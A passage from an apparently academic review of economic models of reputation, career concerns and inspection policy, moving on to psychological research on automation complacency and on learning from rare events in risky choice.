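To explain the extra repayment, Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders came to the laboratory already believing that about 17% of the ordinary borrowers would act honestly. They called this belief a "homemade" prior. In the version above, it raises the borrower's starting reputation from 33% to about 45% and delays the first expected default from the fourth loan to the fifth. They estimated almost the same prior in sessions where 10% of borrowers had honest payoffs and in sessions where none did.

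Each of those estimates used only the first period in which defaults became common, which makes their agreement less impressive. Schmidt estimated the same belief from all the data and found no consistent value across versions of the experiment. In the sessions without honest borrowers, the model with a homemade prior fitted best when Schmidt treated 48% of moves in the first third as coin tosses, and 19% in the last third. Players seem to have needed dozens of repetitions of the eight-loan game to learn how a reputation works near the end.

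In a 1992 experiment that Schmidt describes, Neral and Ochs ran a harder test by cutting the ordinary borrower's payoff for defaulting. The theory predicts that borrowers will not change their behaviour and that lenders will lend less. Each side chooses its odds to keep the other indifferent, so a change in the borrower's payoff affects only the lenders' odds. Neither prediction held, and a homemade prior can't explain why. In a chain-store experiment from the same year, Jung, Kagel and Levin found that stores built reputations even though none of them had tough payoffs, but their play also departed repeatedly from the equilibrium.

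A simpler process may produce a similar pattern. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, assume that some players learn from experience and that others, knowing this, act to teach them what to expect. Their model predicted play in repeated trust games better than a version of the type-based theory that allows for mistakes. A borrower who repays early loans to teach lenders to trust him still has no such reason to repay the last one. The experiments therefore support the broad claim that conduct worsens as the game nears its end much better than they support the exact odds in the table.

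### When everyone already knows how good the agent is

A fixed last round is not the only thing that weakens a reputation. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which first appeared in 1982, describes a manager whose career never ends and who still works less and less. Neither he nor the employers who compete to hire him know how talented he is. His output in year t is

yₜ = η + aₜ + εₜ

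where η is his talent, aₜ is his effort and εₜ is luck. Employers see only the total. They pay him in advance, without bonuses, and his wage equals the output they expect from him. He would have no reason to work if his talent were known, since his pay for the year is already settled. He works only out of career concerns, since good results now raise his later pay.

Employers can work out how hard a manager in his position will try. They subtract that expected effort from his output, which leaves talent plus luck, and average it with what they already believed. The weight they put on the latest year depends on precision, measured here as one divided by the variance. If hₜ is the precision of their estimate before year t and h is the precision of a single year's result, the weight on that result is

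h/(hₜ + h)

Each year adds h to the precision of the estimate, so the denominator keeps growing and the weight shrinks towards zero. If employers start out knowing as much as they would learn from one year's output, the weight is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second and 1/21 in the twentieth.

An extra unit of effort in year t raises the estimate of the manager's talent in each later year s by h/hₛ. Let β be the value today of a unit received next year. He chooses his effort so that its marginal cost equals the sum of βˢ⁻ᵗ × h/hₛ over all later years. The table shows the result when β is 0.9 and effort a costs him a²/2, in which case the efficient level of effort is 1.

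| Year | Weight on that year's output | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.56 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.32 |

In Holmström's model, a young manager works harder than is efficient and an experienced one works too little. Employers expect the young manager's extra effort, so it doesn't mislead them. But if he eased off, they would attribute the lower output to a lack of talent, so he has to keep working hard. Holmström compares his position to a rat race. By year 20, employers have made up their minds about his talent and would attribute a poor year mostly to bad luck, so he has less reason to work hard.

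Certainty about a manager's ability weakens the incentive to work, whether the reputation is good or bad. A manager everyone knows to be mediocre has as little reason to work as one known to be excellent.

Holmström then lets talent drift, by adding a random change to η each year. Employers can no longer settle on a final estimate, because old results become out of date. The weight on the latest result stops falling and levels off at 1 − μ, where

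μ = 1 + r/2 − √(r²/4 + r)

and r is the variance of the yearly change in talent divided by the variance of luck. The marginal cost of effort then settles at β(1 − μ)/(1 − βμ), which with the cost used above is also the level of effort. With β at 0.9, effort levels off at 0.46 if r is 0.01, at 0.71 if r is 0.1 and at 0.85 if r is 1. A manager who doesn't discount the future at all works at the efficient level of 1 however slowly his talent changes, as long as it changes.

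An agent whose abilities might have changed since the principal last checked has more reason to keep trying than one whose abilities are fixed and known. An employer could presumably get a similar effect by moving an experienced manager to unfamiliar work, where his record is a poorer guide to his ability.

### Bonuses over a career

If concern for the future motivates people less as they get older, as in Holmström's result, employers should make up for it with bonuses. Economists can check payroll records to see whether bonuses become a larger share of pay with experience.

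Camargo, Lange and Pastorino tested this prediction in *On the Role of Learning, Human Capital, and Performance Incentives for Wages* (NBER working paper, 2022), using the records of 5,364 male supervisors at a medium-sized American service company from 1981 to 1988. Bonuses averaged about 4% of total pay. Their share of pay rose with experience early on and then fell, and the same pattern appeared in data from another company and two national surveys. The decline later in careers is the opposite of what was predicted.

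Camargo and colleagues explain the hump by adding learning on the job. Effort builds workers' skills as well as raising their current output, so a bonus early in a career has two benefits, while an older worker has less time left to use new skills. They also explain why bonuses are so small. A worker whose ability is uncertain already risks lower future pay after a bad year. With a bonus, he would also earn less in the bad year itself, so workers prefer contracts that depend less on results.

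This evidence counts against the idea that employers replace a fading career incentive with bonuses. The career incentive may still fade, and the payroll records can't rule that out because they don't measure effort. An employer may also respond to the loss by promoting people, supervising them more closely or accepting less work. Camargo and colleagues' own model keeps uncertainty about ability, and learning about it still affects what workers do. The sample covers only supervisors at one company and excludes women because few held such jobs at the time.

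### Why Diamond's borrower and Holmström's manager differ

A good record strengthens the incentive to behave in Diamond's model and weakens it in Holmström's. The effect depends on how much a single bad result can still change the principal's mind about an agent with a long record.

In Diamond's model, one default ends a borrower's credit, however many loans he has repaid. In Holmström's model, a bad year can always be bad luck, and that explanation seems more likely as the record gets longer. The chain store is like Diamond's borrower, since giving in once proves that it is ordinary. It misbehaves only because the end of the game is near.

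The agent's incentive also depends on how much he gains from a better reputation. Holmström's manager gains the same amount from a slightly higher estimate of his talent whether employers rate him highly or not. Holmström also considers a case where output is talent multiplied by effort, so a more talented manager produces more per hour. In that case, the manager works too hard if employers rate him highly and too little if they don't, which is closer to Diamond's result.

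Schmidt in effect changes the lending experiment so that lenders believe any move may go wrong by accident. Suppose they think 5% of intended repayments end up as defaults, and 5% of intended defaults end up as repayments. If a trusted borrower defaults on the seventh of eight loans, the eighth lender may reasonably put it down to an accident. Schmidt's formulas then give the following behaviour for an ordinary borrower on that seventh loan.

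| Reputation before the seventh loan | Chance that he deliberately defaults |
|---|---|
| 82% | 0% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 95% | 18% |
| 98% | 55% |
| 99% | 100% |

Without accidents, a borrower with any of these reputations would always repay the seventh loan, because repaying earns him 60 now and 150 on the last loan, while defaulting earns him 150 now and 10 later. With accidents, a borrower whom lenders are 99% sure of can default and still get the last loan. At 95%, the lender forgives a default only some of the time, and the borrower defaults only as often as he can without making forgiveness a mistake for the lender.

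The lender is sensible to forgive a default. When she is 99% sure that a borrower is honest, the chance that he defaults on the seventh loan is about 6%, and most of that comes from honest borrowers who have had an accident. Ordinary borrowers all default at that level of trust, but they make up only about 1% of the borrowers she trusts this much. She would lose more by refusing everyone who had ever defaulted. Forgiveness makes sense here because she can lose only 100 francs on each loan. If a borrower could do unlimited damage, the rare one who exploits her trust would matter much more.

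### Who buys a good name

Firms face Holmström's problem with their customers, who judge them by results that depend partly on luck. Mailath and Samuelson studied this in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001). Some firms in their model are inept and can only make a low effort, while competent firms choose each period between low effort and costly high effort. Customers see only the result, which is more often good when effort is high. A competent firm works hard to show that it isn't inept.

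Suppose high effort produces a good result 90% of the time and low effort 50% of the time, and customers expect a competent firm to work hard. After each result, customers can use Bayes' rule to update the firm's reputation, meaning the probability that it is competent.

| Reputation now | After a good result | After a bad result | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 17% | 48 |
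| 90% | 94% | 64% | 30 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 95.2% | 4.2 |
| 99.9% | 99.94% | 99.5% | 0.4 |

The difference in the last column is what a firm would lose from a bad result, while the cost of effort is the same in every row. A competent firm with a 99.9% reputation would choose not to make the effort. Customers can work this out, so they would stop expecting effort from such a firm, and good results would no longer distinguish it from an inept one. Mailath and Samuelson conclude that if firms never change type, customers can't count on a competent firm to make the effort forever.

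Their solution resembles Holmström's drifting talent. Each period, the firm has a small chance of changing hands without its customers noticing, and the new owner may be inept. Suppose this chance is 5% and the new owner is as likely to be inept as competent. Even an endless run of good results raises the firm's reputation only to about 95%, and a bad result at that level lowers it to about 76%. The firm always has something to lose, so it keeps making an effort if the effort required is small enough. Its customers therefore get better service than they would if they had no doubt about the firm.

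In the model, competent and inept buyers compete for a firm's name when its owner leaves. A competent buyer is most likely to take over an average reputation, because he can improve it, whereas a very good one leaves him little to gain from his skill. Inept buyers do better with a very good name, which they can profit from until it declines, or with a poor one, which is cheap. A spotless record may therefore belong to an inept owner who did nothing to earn it and is less able to maintain it.

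That result depends heavily on customers not noticing the sale. A principal who knows that a new team has taken over an old firm can discount the old record. The argument is also about who would pay for a reputation, so it doesn't show that an agent who earned his own record is likely to have become careless.

### Why reputations fade when monitoring is imperfect

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) showed that an ordinary agent can't pass for a commitment type forever if others see his conduct through noisy signals. Their argument runs roughly as follows. Customers who use Bayes' rule to update the probability that a firm is committed can't keep changing their minds by large amounts, so their estimate must settle down. Suppose it settles at 80% when the firm is in fact ordinary. If the two types still behaved differently, customers would keep learning from new results which type they faced,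 and the estimate would keep moving. So customers must expect an ordinary firm to work as hard as a committed one. But then they have little reason to react to a bad result, and an ordinary firm can work less with almost no harm to its reputation. It does so, the results get worse, and the customers' expectation proves wrong. The estimate can therefore settle only where customers know that the firm is ordinary.

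This result describes only the limit and doesn't specify how long the process takes. In the earlier example, the firm that sells customised and standard products earns 2 by working hard for a trusting customer and 3 by slacking. Suppose customers are 99.9% sure that it is committed to hard work, they expect an ordinary firm to slack, and results are good 90% of the time with high effort and 50% with low. If the firm stops working hard, its reputation takes about 15 periods on average to fall below 50%, the point at which customers switch to the standard product. Even if every result were bad, it would take five periods.

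A reputation can also be very profitable before it fades. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) explains that Fudenberg and Levine showed a patient enough firm can secure an average payoff close to the 2 it would earn if it could bind itself to high effort, even when customers see its effort only through noisy signals. The two results are compatible because even a very patient firm, which cares about thousands of future periods, may earn most of its profit from the reputation long before customers learn the truth.

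Customers are harmed while they still trust a firm that has stopped making an effort. The later fading of the firm's reputation does not itself harm them, since their beliefs become more accurate as it happens. The result does not apply to an agent who would behave well without a reputation to protect, or to one whose type might change, as in the model with new owners.

In this model, signals arrive every period even if no one monitors the agent, but a principal who has stopped monitoring may receive none. The firm in the example loses its reputation after about 15 periods of slacking because customers see each result. If they saw none, their estimate would stay at 99.9% however long the firm slacked.

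## The case for continuing to inspect a trusted agent

A principal who stops monitoring stops receiving evidence about the agent, but she can still work out what he probably does when nobody is looking. If his work can deteriorate and he knows that no check is coming, her trust in him should fall over time even if she sees nothing go wrong. Several economists have modelled how such a principal decides when and how closely to check. In most of their models, checks pause or become rarer after good results. They rarely stop for good while the principal still depends on the agent's effort.

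### Trust that decays between inspections

*The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) models a principal who keeps deciding whether to go on relying on an agent. One example is a government that gives aid to another country on condition that it controls corruption. The agent's quality is either high or low. Shocks arrive at random at rate λ, and after a shock quality is high with a probability equal to the agent's effort at that moment. Quality stays the same between shocks, so a careless agent may keep high quality for years by luck.

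While the principal approves the agent, she gains H a year if his quality is high and loses L a year if it is low, but she doesn't see which. She can pay k for an inspection that reveals his current quality exactly. The agent earns u a year while she approves him, and full effort costs him c a year. She can't commit to future inspections, so she inspects only when the information is worth the price.

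The agent's reputation p is the probability she gives to high quality. Between inspections it changes according to

dp/dt = λ(η − p)

where η is the effort she expects from him, between 0 and 1. She approves him as long as p is above L/(H + L).

Suppose that H, L and u are all 1, full effort costs 0.36 a year and an inspection costs 0.5. Shocks arrive once every ten years on average, so λ is 0.1. Suppose also that a failed inspection ends the relationship, as it does in one of the possible equilibria. Both sides discount the future at 20% a year, which may include the chance that the relationship ends for some other reason.

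After an inspection finds high quality, the principal doesn't inspect again for about three and a half years, a period Achim and Knoepfle call *blind trust*. At first she is certain of the agent's quality, so she would learn nothing from another inspection. She knows he makes no effort during this time, so p, the probability she assigns to high quality, falls until it reaches 71%, when an inspection becomes worth its cost.

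The agent makes no effort before inspections may begin because effort benefits him only if his quality is still high at the next inspection. The earlier he makes it, the more likely a later shock is to undo it, and the more he discounts the reward. Here, high quality is worth 26% less to him for each extra year until inspections may begin. Effort is only just worthwhile at that point, so it isn't worthwhile earlier.

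Once p reaches 71%, the principal inspects at random, at a constant rate of about 3.5 times a year. Choosing a fixed date would not work. If the agent were sure of an inspection at that point, he would work in the run-up to it, and she would then prefer to save the cost. If he expected no inspection he wouldn't work, and she would want to inspect. In equilibrium, she inspects at the rate that makes effort just worthwhile for him, which is

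σ = (r + λ)(c/λ) / (U − c/λ)

where r is the discount rate and U is the amount he would lose if an inspection found low quality instead of high. He works just enough to make her indifferent between inspecting now and waiting. His effort starts at zero and rises as p falls, and p would level off just above 59% if no inspection took place.

About 30% of the first inspections after a break find low quality. If the agent passes, p returns to 100% and another break begins. His tenth pass earns him the same break as his first, because each inspection reveals his quality completely and older results add no information. Under the one-period rule, by contrast, every clean task brings the principal closer to ending inspections for good.

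What happens after a failed inspection depends on what each side expects. If the principal expects no effort, she never inspects again, so the agent has no reason to make any. If she expects him to recover, he makes full effort while she withholds approval, and she inspects at a predictable time, once p has risen far enough. He therefore works harder during this period than when she trusts him. Achim and Knoepfle show that the principal never does worse with recovery than with a breakdown. She can gain more if he can report an improvement, because she then inspects when he reports one instead of guessing when to look. While she trusts him, his reports are useless because he would always say that all is well.

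Achim and Knoepfle point to similar real cycles. OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, leaves at least two years between inspections. Donors have frozen aid to Kenya and Pakistan in response to rising corruption, then resumed it in response to reforms. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. OSHA sets its break by rule, which is a form of commitment, whereas the principal in the model can't commit to anything.

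### When cheaper inspections reduce effort

In this model, cheaper inspections can end the agent's effort altogether. The table compares the example above with one in which an inspection costs 0.1.

| | Inspection costs 0.5 | Inspection costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Break after a pass | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Reputation at the end of the break | 71% | 86% |
| Next inspection | At random, 3.5 months later on average | Immediately |
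| Agent's effort | None during the break, some after it | None |
| Value of the relationship to the agent after a pass | 3.91 | 3.57 |
| Value of the relationship to the principal after a pass | 2.41 | 2.89 |

Effort costs the agent 0.36 a year and protects him against shocks that arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year, so it is worthwhile only if he would lose at least 3.6 by failing an inspection. Part of that loss would be the periods after each pass when he is trusted without inspection, earning 1 a year and making no effort. Cheaper inspections shorten these periods and reduce the value of the relationship to 3.57, so effort is no longer worthwhile.

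The principal still does better in this example, because she saves more on inspections than she loses through the agent's idleness. The effect on effort also depends on the agent being close to giving up anyway. If full effort cost him 0.3 a year, he would make some effort at either inspection price. Still, the example shows that a principal who buys a cheaper way to check people can't assume they will work harder. In Diamond's lending model, the prospect of cheap monitoring also weakens an agent's incentives, but it does so because getting caught no longer ends his borrowing.

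### Reputation built up in order to exploit it

Liu (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, finds reputation cycles in a market where each customer buys only once and must pay to see how the firm behaved in the past. The firm is either good or opportunistic. An opportunistic firm behaves well until even the customers who buy the longest record can no longer see its last offence. If no customer looks back more than four transactions, for example, four good ones in a row are enough. The firm then exploits the customers who trust it most, as Liu puts it, and starts to rebuild its reputation.

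In Liu's 2006 version of the paper, customers always choose at random how much of the record to buy, and, as Achim and Knoepfle note, they do so in the same way every period. No customer deals with the firm twice, so none can check less because an earlier check went well. The firm's conduct goes in cycles, while average checking stays constant. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, the principal's checking goes in cycles too.

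In Liu's model, an opportunistic firm cheats when its visible record is longest and cleanest. In Achim and Knoepfle's, the agent stops working as soon as he passes an inspection, and his quality then deteriorates slowly. A principal can guard against the first kind of agent by looking further back in his record, but older results don't help against the second.

### Random or scheduled inspections

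In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) consider a principal who commits at the outset to a complete inspection policy. The agent is a firm whose quality changes much as it does in Achim and Knoepfle's model. The firm's profit is proportional to its reputation, and every inspection makes its quality public. Varas and colleagues look for the best policy that makes the firm work as hard as it can at all times.

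Let T be the time until the next inspection and c the cost of effort. The firm works hard at a given moment if

λ/(r + λ) × E[e^(−(r + λ)T)] ≥ c

The firm gains 1/(r + λ) when an inspection finds high quality instead of low. Multiplying by λ gives the gain from effort if the inspection were immediate. The expected value E[…] reduces that gain because the firm discounts a later reward and another shock may undo its work before the inspection.

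If r is 0.1 and λ and c are both 0.4, the expected value has to be at least 0.5. If the principal inspects on fixed dates, the firm's incentive to work is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. To motivate the firm even then, she must inspect every 1.39 years. For the rest of the interval the firm has more incentive than it needs, and she pays for the excess.

If she inspects at random at a constant rate m, the expected value is m/(m + 0.5) however long ago the last inspection was. It equals 0.5 when m is 0.5, or one inspection every two years on average. She gets the same effort with about 30% fewer inspections than on a fixed schedule.

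But random inspections are a poor way to learn about the firm. At this rate, 22% of them happen within six months of the previous one. If the firm's best effort still leaves a 10% chance that a shock lowers its quality, a firm that passed six months ago is 98% likely to be good. A principal who wants the information for its own sake, for instance to find a safety hazard, does better to wait until she is less sure of the firm's quality. If the firm has little temptation to slack, she should inspect on fixed dates.

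When both purposes matter, Varas and colleagues find that the best policy combines scheduled and random inspections. The principal leaves a firm alone for a set period after each inspection. When this "holiday" ends, she inspects some firms at once and the rest at random, at a constant rate. With the numbers above, after a one-year holiday she inspects 65% of firms immediately and the rest at a rate of once every two years. The longer the holiday, the larger the share she inspects as soon as it ends, reaching 100% for a holiday of 1.39 years.

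These two reasons for inspecting may explain some familiar practices. American aviation rules require certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. Restaurant hygiene inspectors usually come unannounced, perhaps because a restaurant could clean its kitchen the night before an announced visit.

A firm's long-run record plays almost no part in this policy. The inspection holiday may depend on the result of the last inspection, but a firm that has passed twenty in a row faces the same schedule as one that has passed only the latest. The firm's quality may have changed since the last inspection, and the principal learns nothing more about that from the earlier ones.

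### Why commitment matters

Under a purely random policy, an inspection sometimes falls the day after a clean result, when the principal is almost certain the firm will pass again, so she would be tempted to cancel it. If the firm expected her to cancel, it would stop making an effort after every pass, as the agent does under blind trust.

The principal in Achim and Knoepfle's model can't commit to inspecting when she expects to find nothing. If she could, she would do better. In the long run she would either inspect at a fixed rate while always approving the agent and getting full effort from him, or give up on him completely. The breaks from inspection in the model therefore result from her inability to commit, and they don't show that a trusted agent is safe to leave alone.

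Aghion and Tirole's manager had the opposite problem. She wanted to commit to checking her subordinate less than she would later choose to, so that he would keep looking for good projects. Whether a principal should commit to more checks or fewer depends on how they affect the agent's effort. He will work harder if a check might catch him slacking, but less hard if it might lead her to overrule him.

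An organisation can commit to inspections by writing a schedule into its rules or by giving the job to a separate team. It has to avoid cutting the budget when the inspections keep finding nothing and look most wasteful.

### Rarer checks that reveal more

In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong 2022), an employer commits to a plan for monitoring a worker and for dismissing him, choosing both how often to check and how reliable the checks are. The worker earns a fixed wage and has no hidden ability or honesty, so the employer only needs to find out whether he is working now.

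In the best plan, the employer looks for evidence of shirking and dismisses the worker as soon as she finds some. The evidence can mislead, because it sometimes turns up when he is working. If f is the rate at which it turns up when he works and f × ℓ is the higher rate when he shirks, he keeps working as long as

f × (ℓ − 1) × J ≥ e

where J is the present value of his job and e is the cost of effort. The left side is the extra risk of dismissal from shirking multiplied by what he would lose.

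As long as no bad evidence turns up, the job becomes worth more to the worker. He risks an undeserved dismissal early on, and the employer makes up for this with a safer job later. Once he has more to lose, a smaller added risk of dismissal for shirking is enough to keep him working, so the employer looks for evidence that turns up less often but is more reliable when it does.

In the table's example, the wage is worth 2 a year to the worker, effort costs him 1 a year, the discount rate is 10% and his job is worth 7 to him at the start. A job he was certain to keep would be worth 10. The cost of monitoring follows the formula Wong uses as the leading example.

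| Years without bad evidence | Value of the job | Bad signals per 100 years if he works | Bad signals per 100 years if he shirks | Yearly cost of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 12.2 | 26.5 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 15.4 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 12.6 | 0.073 |
| 20 | 9.7 | 0.5 | 10.8 | 0.087 |

A new worker is about twice as likely to trigger the evidence the employer acts on if he shirks than if he works. A worker with twenty clean years is about twenty times as likely. The employer acts on evidence against the experienced worker far less often but spends 80% more a year on monitoring him, so counting inspections would understate how closely she watches him.

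This worker keeps making full effort throughout his career, unlike Holmström's manager, whose effort falls as his record lengthens. He has more to lose every year, and a single piece of bad evidence is still enough for him to lose it all. Every dismissal in the model is a mistake, because he never shirks. In the example, he has a 46% chance of eventually losing the job to a false alarm.

Monitoring becomes very rare but never stops. Wong notes that this pattern fits data from 1981 showing that people who have been in a job longer are less likely to leave or lose it. Other theories explain the same fact. For example, workers who suit their jobs tend to stay in them. The data therefore don't show that employers monitor this way.

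Wong's 2023 version of the paper also covers an employer who is willing to stop asking for effort. The employer's best plan starts with a trial period of fixed length, which may lead to tenure. In this model, a tenured worker shirks permanently and is no longer monitored. The employer knows this in advance and grants tenure as a reward for earlier work.

### Changing what the checks look for

A principal can also monitor as much as before but look for different things. In *Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring* (Dai, Wang and Yang, 2019), she divides a fixed monitoring capacity between looking for proof that the agent is working and looking for proof that he is shirking. A new agent has little to lose, so the threat of dismissal barely motivates him, and she looks only for proof of good work, which she rewards. Once his stake in the job is large enough, she looks mainly for proof of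 shirking and dismisses him if she finds it. The paper compares this with universities, where publications matter more for junior staff than for senior staff.

In other models, monitoring follows no simple pattern. Piskorski and Westerfield (2016) let the principal choose how likely she is to discover that the agent is diverting profits to himself, and better past performance can lead her to monitor either more or less. *Costly monitoring, dynamic incentives, and default* (2015) similarly finds that a lender's probability of monitoring need not move steadily in one direction as the borrower's position improves.

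Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, return to an agent with a fixed type, good or bad. The principal keeps him on probation while she tests him, and a bad agent can pay to imitate a good one. She can't commit to future tests, though she has to hire him if he passes and dismiss him if he fails. If a test is too demanding, the bad agent imitates the good one and she learns nothing. A test that only looks for failures can therefore catch him at a rate of at most

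c/(V − F)

where c is the cost of imitation, F is his payoff from dismissal and V is his expected payoff from staying on probation. Suppose that c is 1.6 and F is −1. When V is −0.8, she can catch him at a rate of up to 8 per unit of time. By the time V has risen to −0.44, the limit is 2.9. The test gets weaker as the agent goes on without failing, although she trusts him more, because he now has more reason to cheat on it.

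A principal who could commit would keep the test equally demanding throughout, even when she was almost certain that the agent was good. Cetemen and Dilmé also find that a principal who looks only for failures never hires the agent just because she has found none. She continues until her belief about the agent reaches a point where she also looks for positive proof. The result assumes that she has a decisive test for telling good agents from bad, and employers often have no such test for honesty.

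### How the predictions compare

The table shows what each principal can promise, whether the agent has a lasting trait, and what happens to monitoring when no bad news arrives.

| Model | What the principal can commit to | Does the agent's trait persist? | Path of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achim and Knoepfle | Nothing | Partly: quality lasts until the next shock | Zero after each pass, then random at a constant rate |
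| Liu | Nothing; each customer buys once | Yes: the firm is good or opportunistic | Random, with the same odds every period |
| Varas and colleagues | The full inspection policy | Partly: quality lasts until the next shock | Random at a constant rate, on fixed dates, or a holiday followed by random checks |
| Wong | The full monitoring and dismissal plan | No: only current effort is hidden | Rarer but more reliable, at a cost that eventually rises; zero only with tenure |
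| Piskorski and Westerfield | A long-term contract | No: only current conduct is hidden | Can rise or fall after good performance |
| Dai and colleagues | The full monitoring and pay plan | No: only current effort is hidden | Same total, moving from proof of work to proof of shirking |
| Cetemen and Dilmé | Only to hire after a pass and dismiss after a fail | Yes: the agent is good or bad | Weaker tests during probation, ending when she hires or dismisses him |

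## The case that monitors relax more than the evidence warrants

Most of the principals in the models so far judge a clean record correctly. They may still monitor too little, because they can't commit to more or because a successful executive has bargained for less. Psychologists who study how people work with machines think real monitors are less careful, and that a run of good results leads them to check less often and less closely than the results justify. Critics reply that a person with several jobs to do should look less often at the one that rarely goes wrong, and that even an ideal monitor would miss some failures.

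### Automation complacency

Psychologists call poor monitoring of a machine that usually works *automation complacency*. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Many use a simplified flight simulator on a desktop computer. The participant steers by hand and manages the fuel while an automated routine watches the engine gauges and corrects malfunctions. The participant must step in when the routine misses one.

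Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 1993, with four half-hour sessions for each person. An automated routine detected 87.5% of malfunctions throughout for some participants and 56.25% for others. For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the switching routine detected about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 33% for those with a constant routine. The difference appeared after about twenty minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants detected the failures reliably whatever the level of automation.

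Correct updating doesn't easily explain these results. People have no reason to trust a routine that misses almost half of all malfunctions, yet those whose routine stayed at that level also monitored it badly. People seem to have relaxed because the routine's performance was steady, whether good or poor, and because other work needed their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

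Complacency is linked to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system with an aid that was right several times in a row, then gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, presumably because a missing answer is easier to notice than a wrong one.

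### When a missed signal is not a lapse

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that experiments like these don't show complacency. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that the word serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Because a person can look at only one thing at a time, even someone who divides attention perfectly will sometimes miss a brief signal while looking elsewhere. They argue that a monitor is complacent only if he looks less often than an optimal observer would. A detection rate can't show this, because it measures neither how often he looked nor how often he should have. Moray later called the opposite fault, looking too often, scepticism.

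Applying the criterion requires a way to calculate the optimal rate. John Senders, an American engineering psychologist, borrowed one from communication theory. If a gauge never fluctuates faster than W cycles a second, an observer who looks 2W times a second can reconstruct all its movements. A gauge that completes at most one swing every 20 seconds must therefore be checked every 10 seconds. Senders tested this on five students who watched a bank of dials. They looked more often at the faster dials, roughly in line with the theory, but they looked at the slow dials more than they needed to, which is the opposite of complacency, and at the fast ones too little.

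Senders's rule ignores what a failure costs and what a look costs. Suppose failures arrive at rate φ, each costs D a minute until the monitor notices it, and each look costs k because it takes attention from other work. If he looks every T minutes, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average. His total cost per minute is then about

k/T + φDT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2k/(φD))

Suppose k is 1 and D is 2. If failures come once every 100 minutes on average, the monitor should look every 10 minutes. If a long record shows that they come only once every 400 minutes, he should look every 20 minutes. He will then take 10 minutes on average to notice a failure, up from 5, which an experimenter could easily mistake for complacency. If he kept looking every 10 minutes, his total cost would be 25% above the minimum. If he relaxed too far and looked every 30 minutes, it would be only 8%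 above, so moderate complacency does little harm at these stakes and is hard to detect from its costs.

The calculation changes if a failure signal vanishes after a short time w, as signals in laboratory tasks often do. Suppose catching one is worth L. A monitor who looks every T minutes, with T at least as long as w, catches a share w/T of the failures, and his net gain per minute is

(φLw − k)/T

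He should look just often enough to catch every signal if φLw is larger than k, and never look if it is smaller. This is the one-period rule again, so an ideal monitor might detect 100% of failures or none. An intermediate rate such as 33% could still be ideal if the cost of a look varies, because he would then look only when his other tasks were quiet. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's figure could therefore reflect a lapse or a sensible compromise, depending on what the participants stood to lose on each task.

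*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of test to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, finds the strategy with the lowest penalty, and scores participants from an earlier experiment against it. The best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. This can happen when signals are short-lived, even though a reliable machine would seem to need fewer checks. As long as failures are frequent enough to be worth catching, the best interval between checks is the length of the signal.

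On this measure, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, and their performance was poor by an objective standard. But they became more efficient with time, and they should have become less efficient if a growing record of success had been lulling them. By this analysis, complacency doesn't explain their poor results. The analysis rests on one data set and on the costs the model assigns, but it directly addresses Moray and Inagaki's challenge.

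Some researchers use a more forgiving standard, the best a person could do with human limits. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (2021) models a driver who alternates between the road and a task inside the car. He can see little or nothing of the task he isn't attending to, so he becomes less certain about it the longer he looks away. The model derives his pattern of glances as the best response to these limits. With this method, a modeller can make almost any behaviour look optimal by adding enough limits, so a limit explains a lapse only if researchers have measured it separately, for example by timing how long a glance takes.

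### Learning from a run without losses

A monitor who checks often enough can still draw the wrong conclusion from what he sees. Psychologists have studied this error with simple gambles, which resemble the choice between paying for a check and risking a loss.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared two ways of learning about a gamble. Some people read the odds. Others started with no information and drew outcomes from two boxes on a screen, for free and as often as they liked, before making one choice that counted. The table shows the share of each group that chose the gamble over the certain amount.

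| Choice | After reading the odds | After drawing samples |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or take a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 for certain, or take an 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |
| Win 3 for certain, or take a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 for certain, or take an 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |

The top row is closest to monitoring. Losing 3 for certain is like paying for a check, and taking the gamble, which loses 3.2 on average, is like skipping it. Most people who read the odds chose the certain loss, while most people who learned by sampling chose the gamble. In every row, people who sampled chose as if they gave the rarer outcome less weight than people who read the odds did.

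### How much small samples explain

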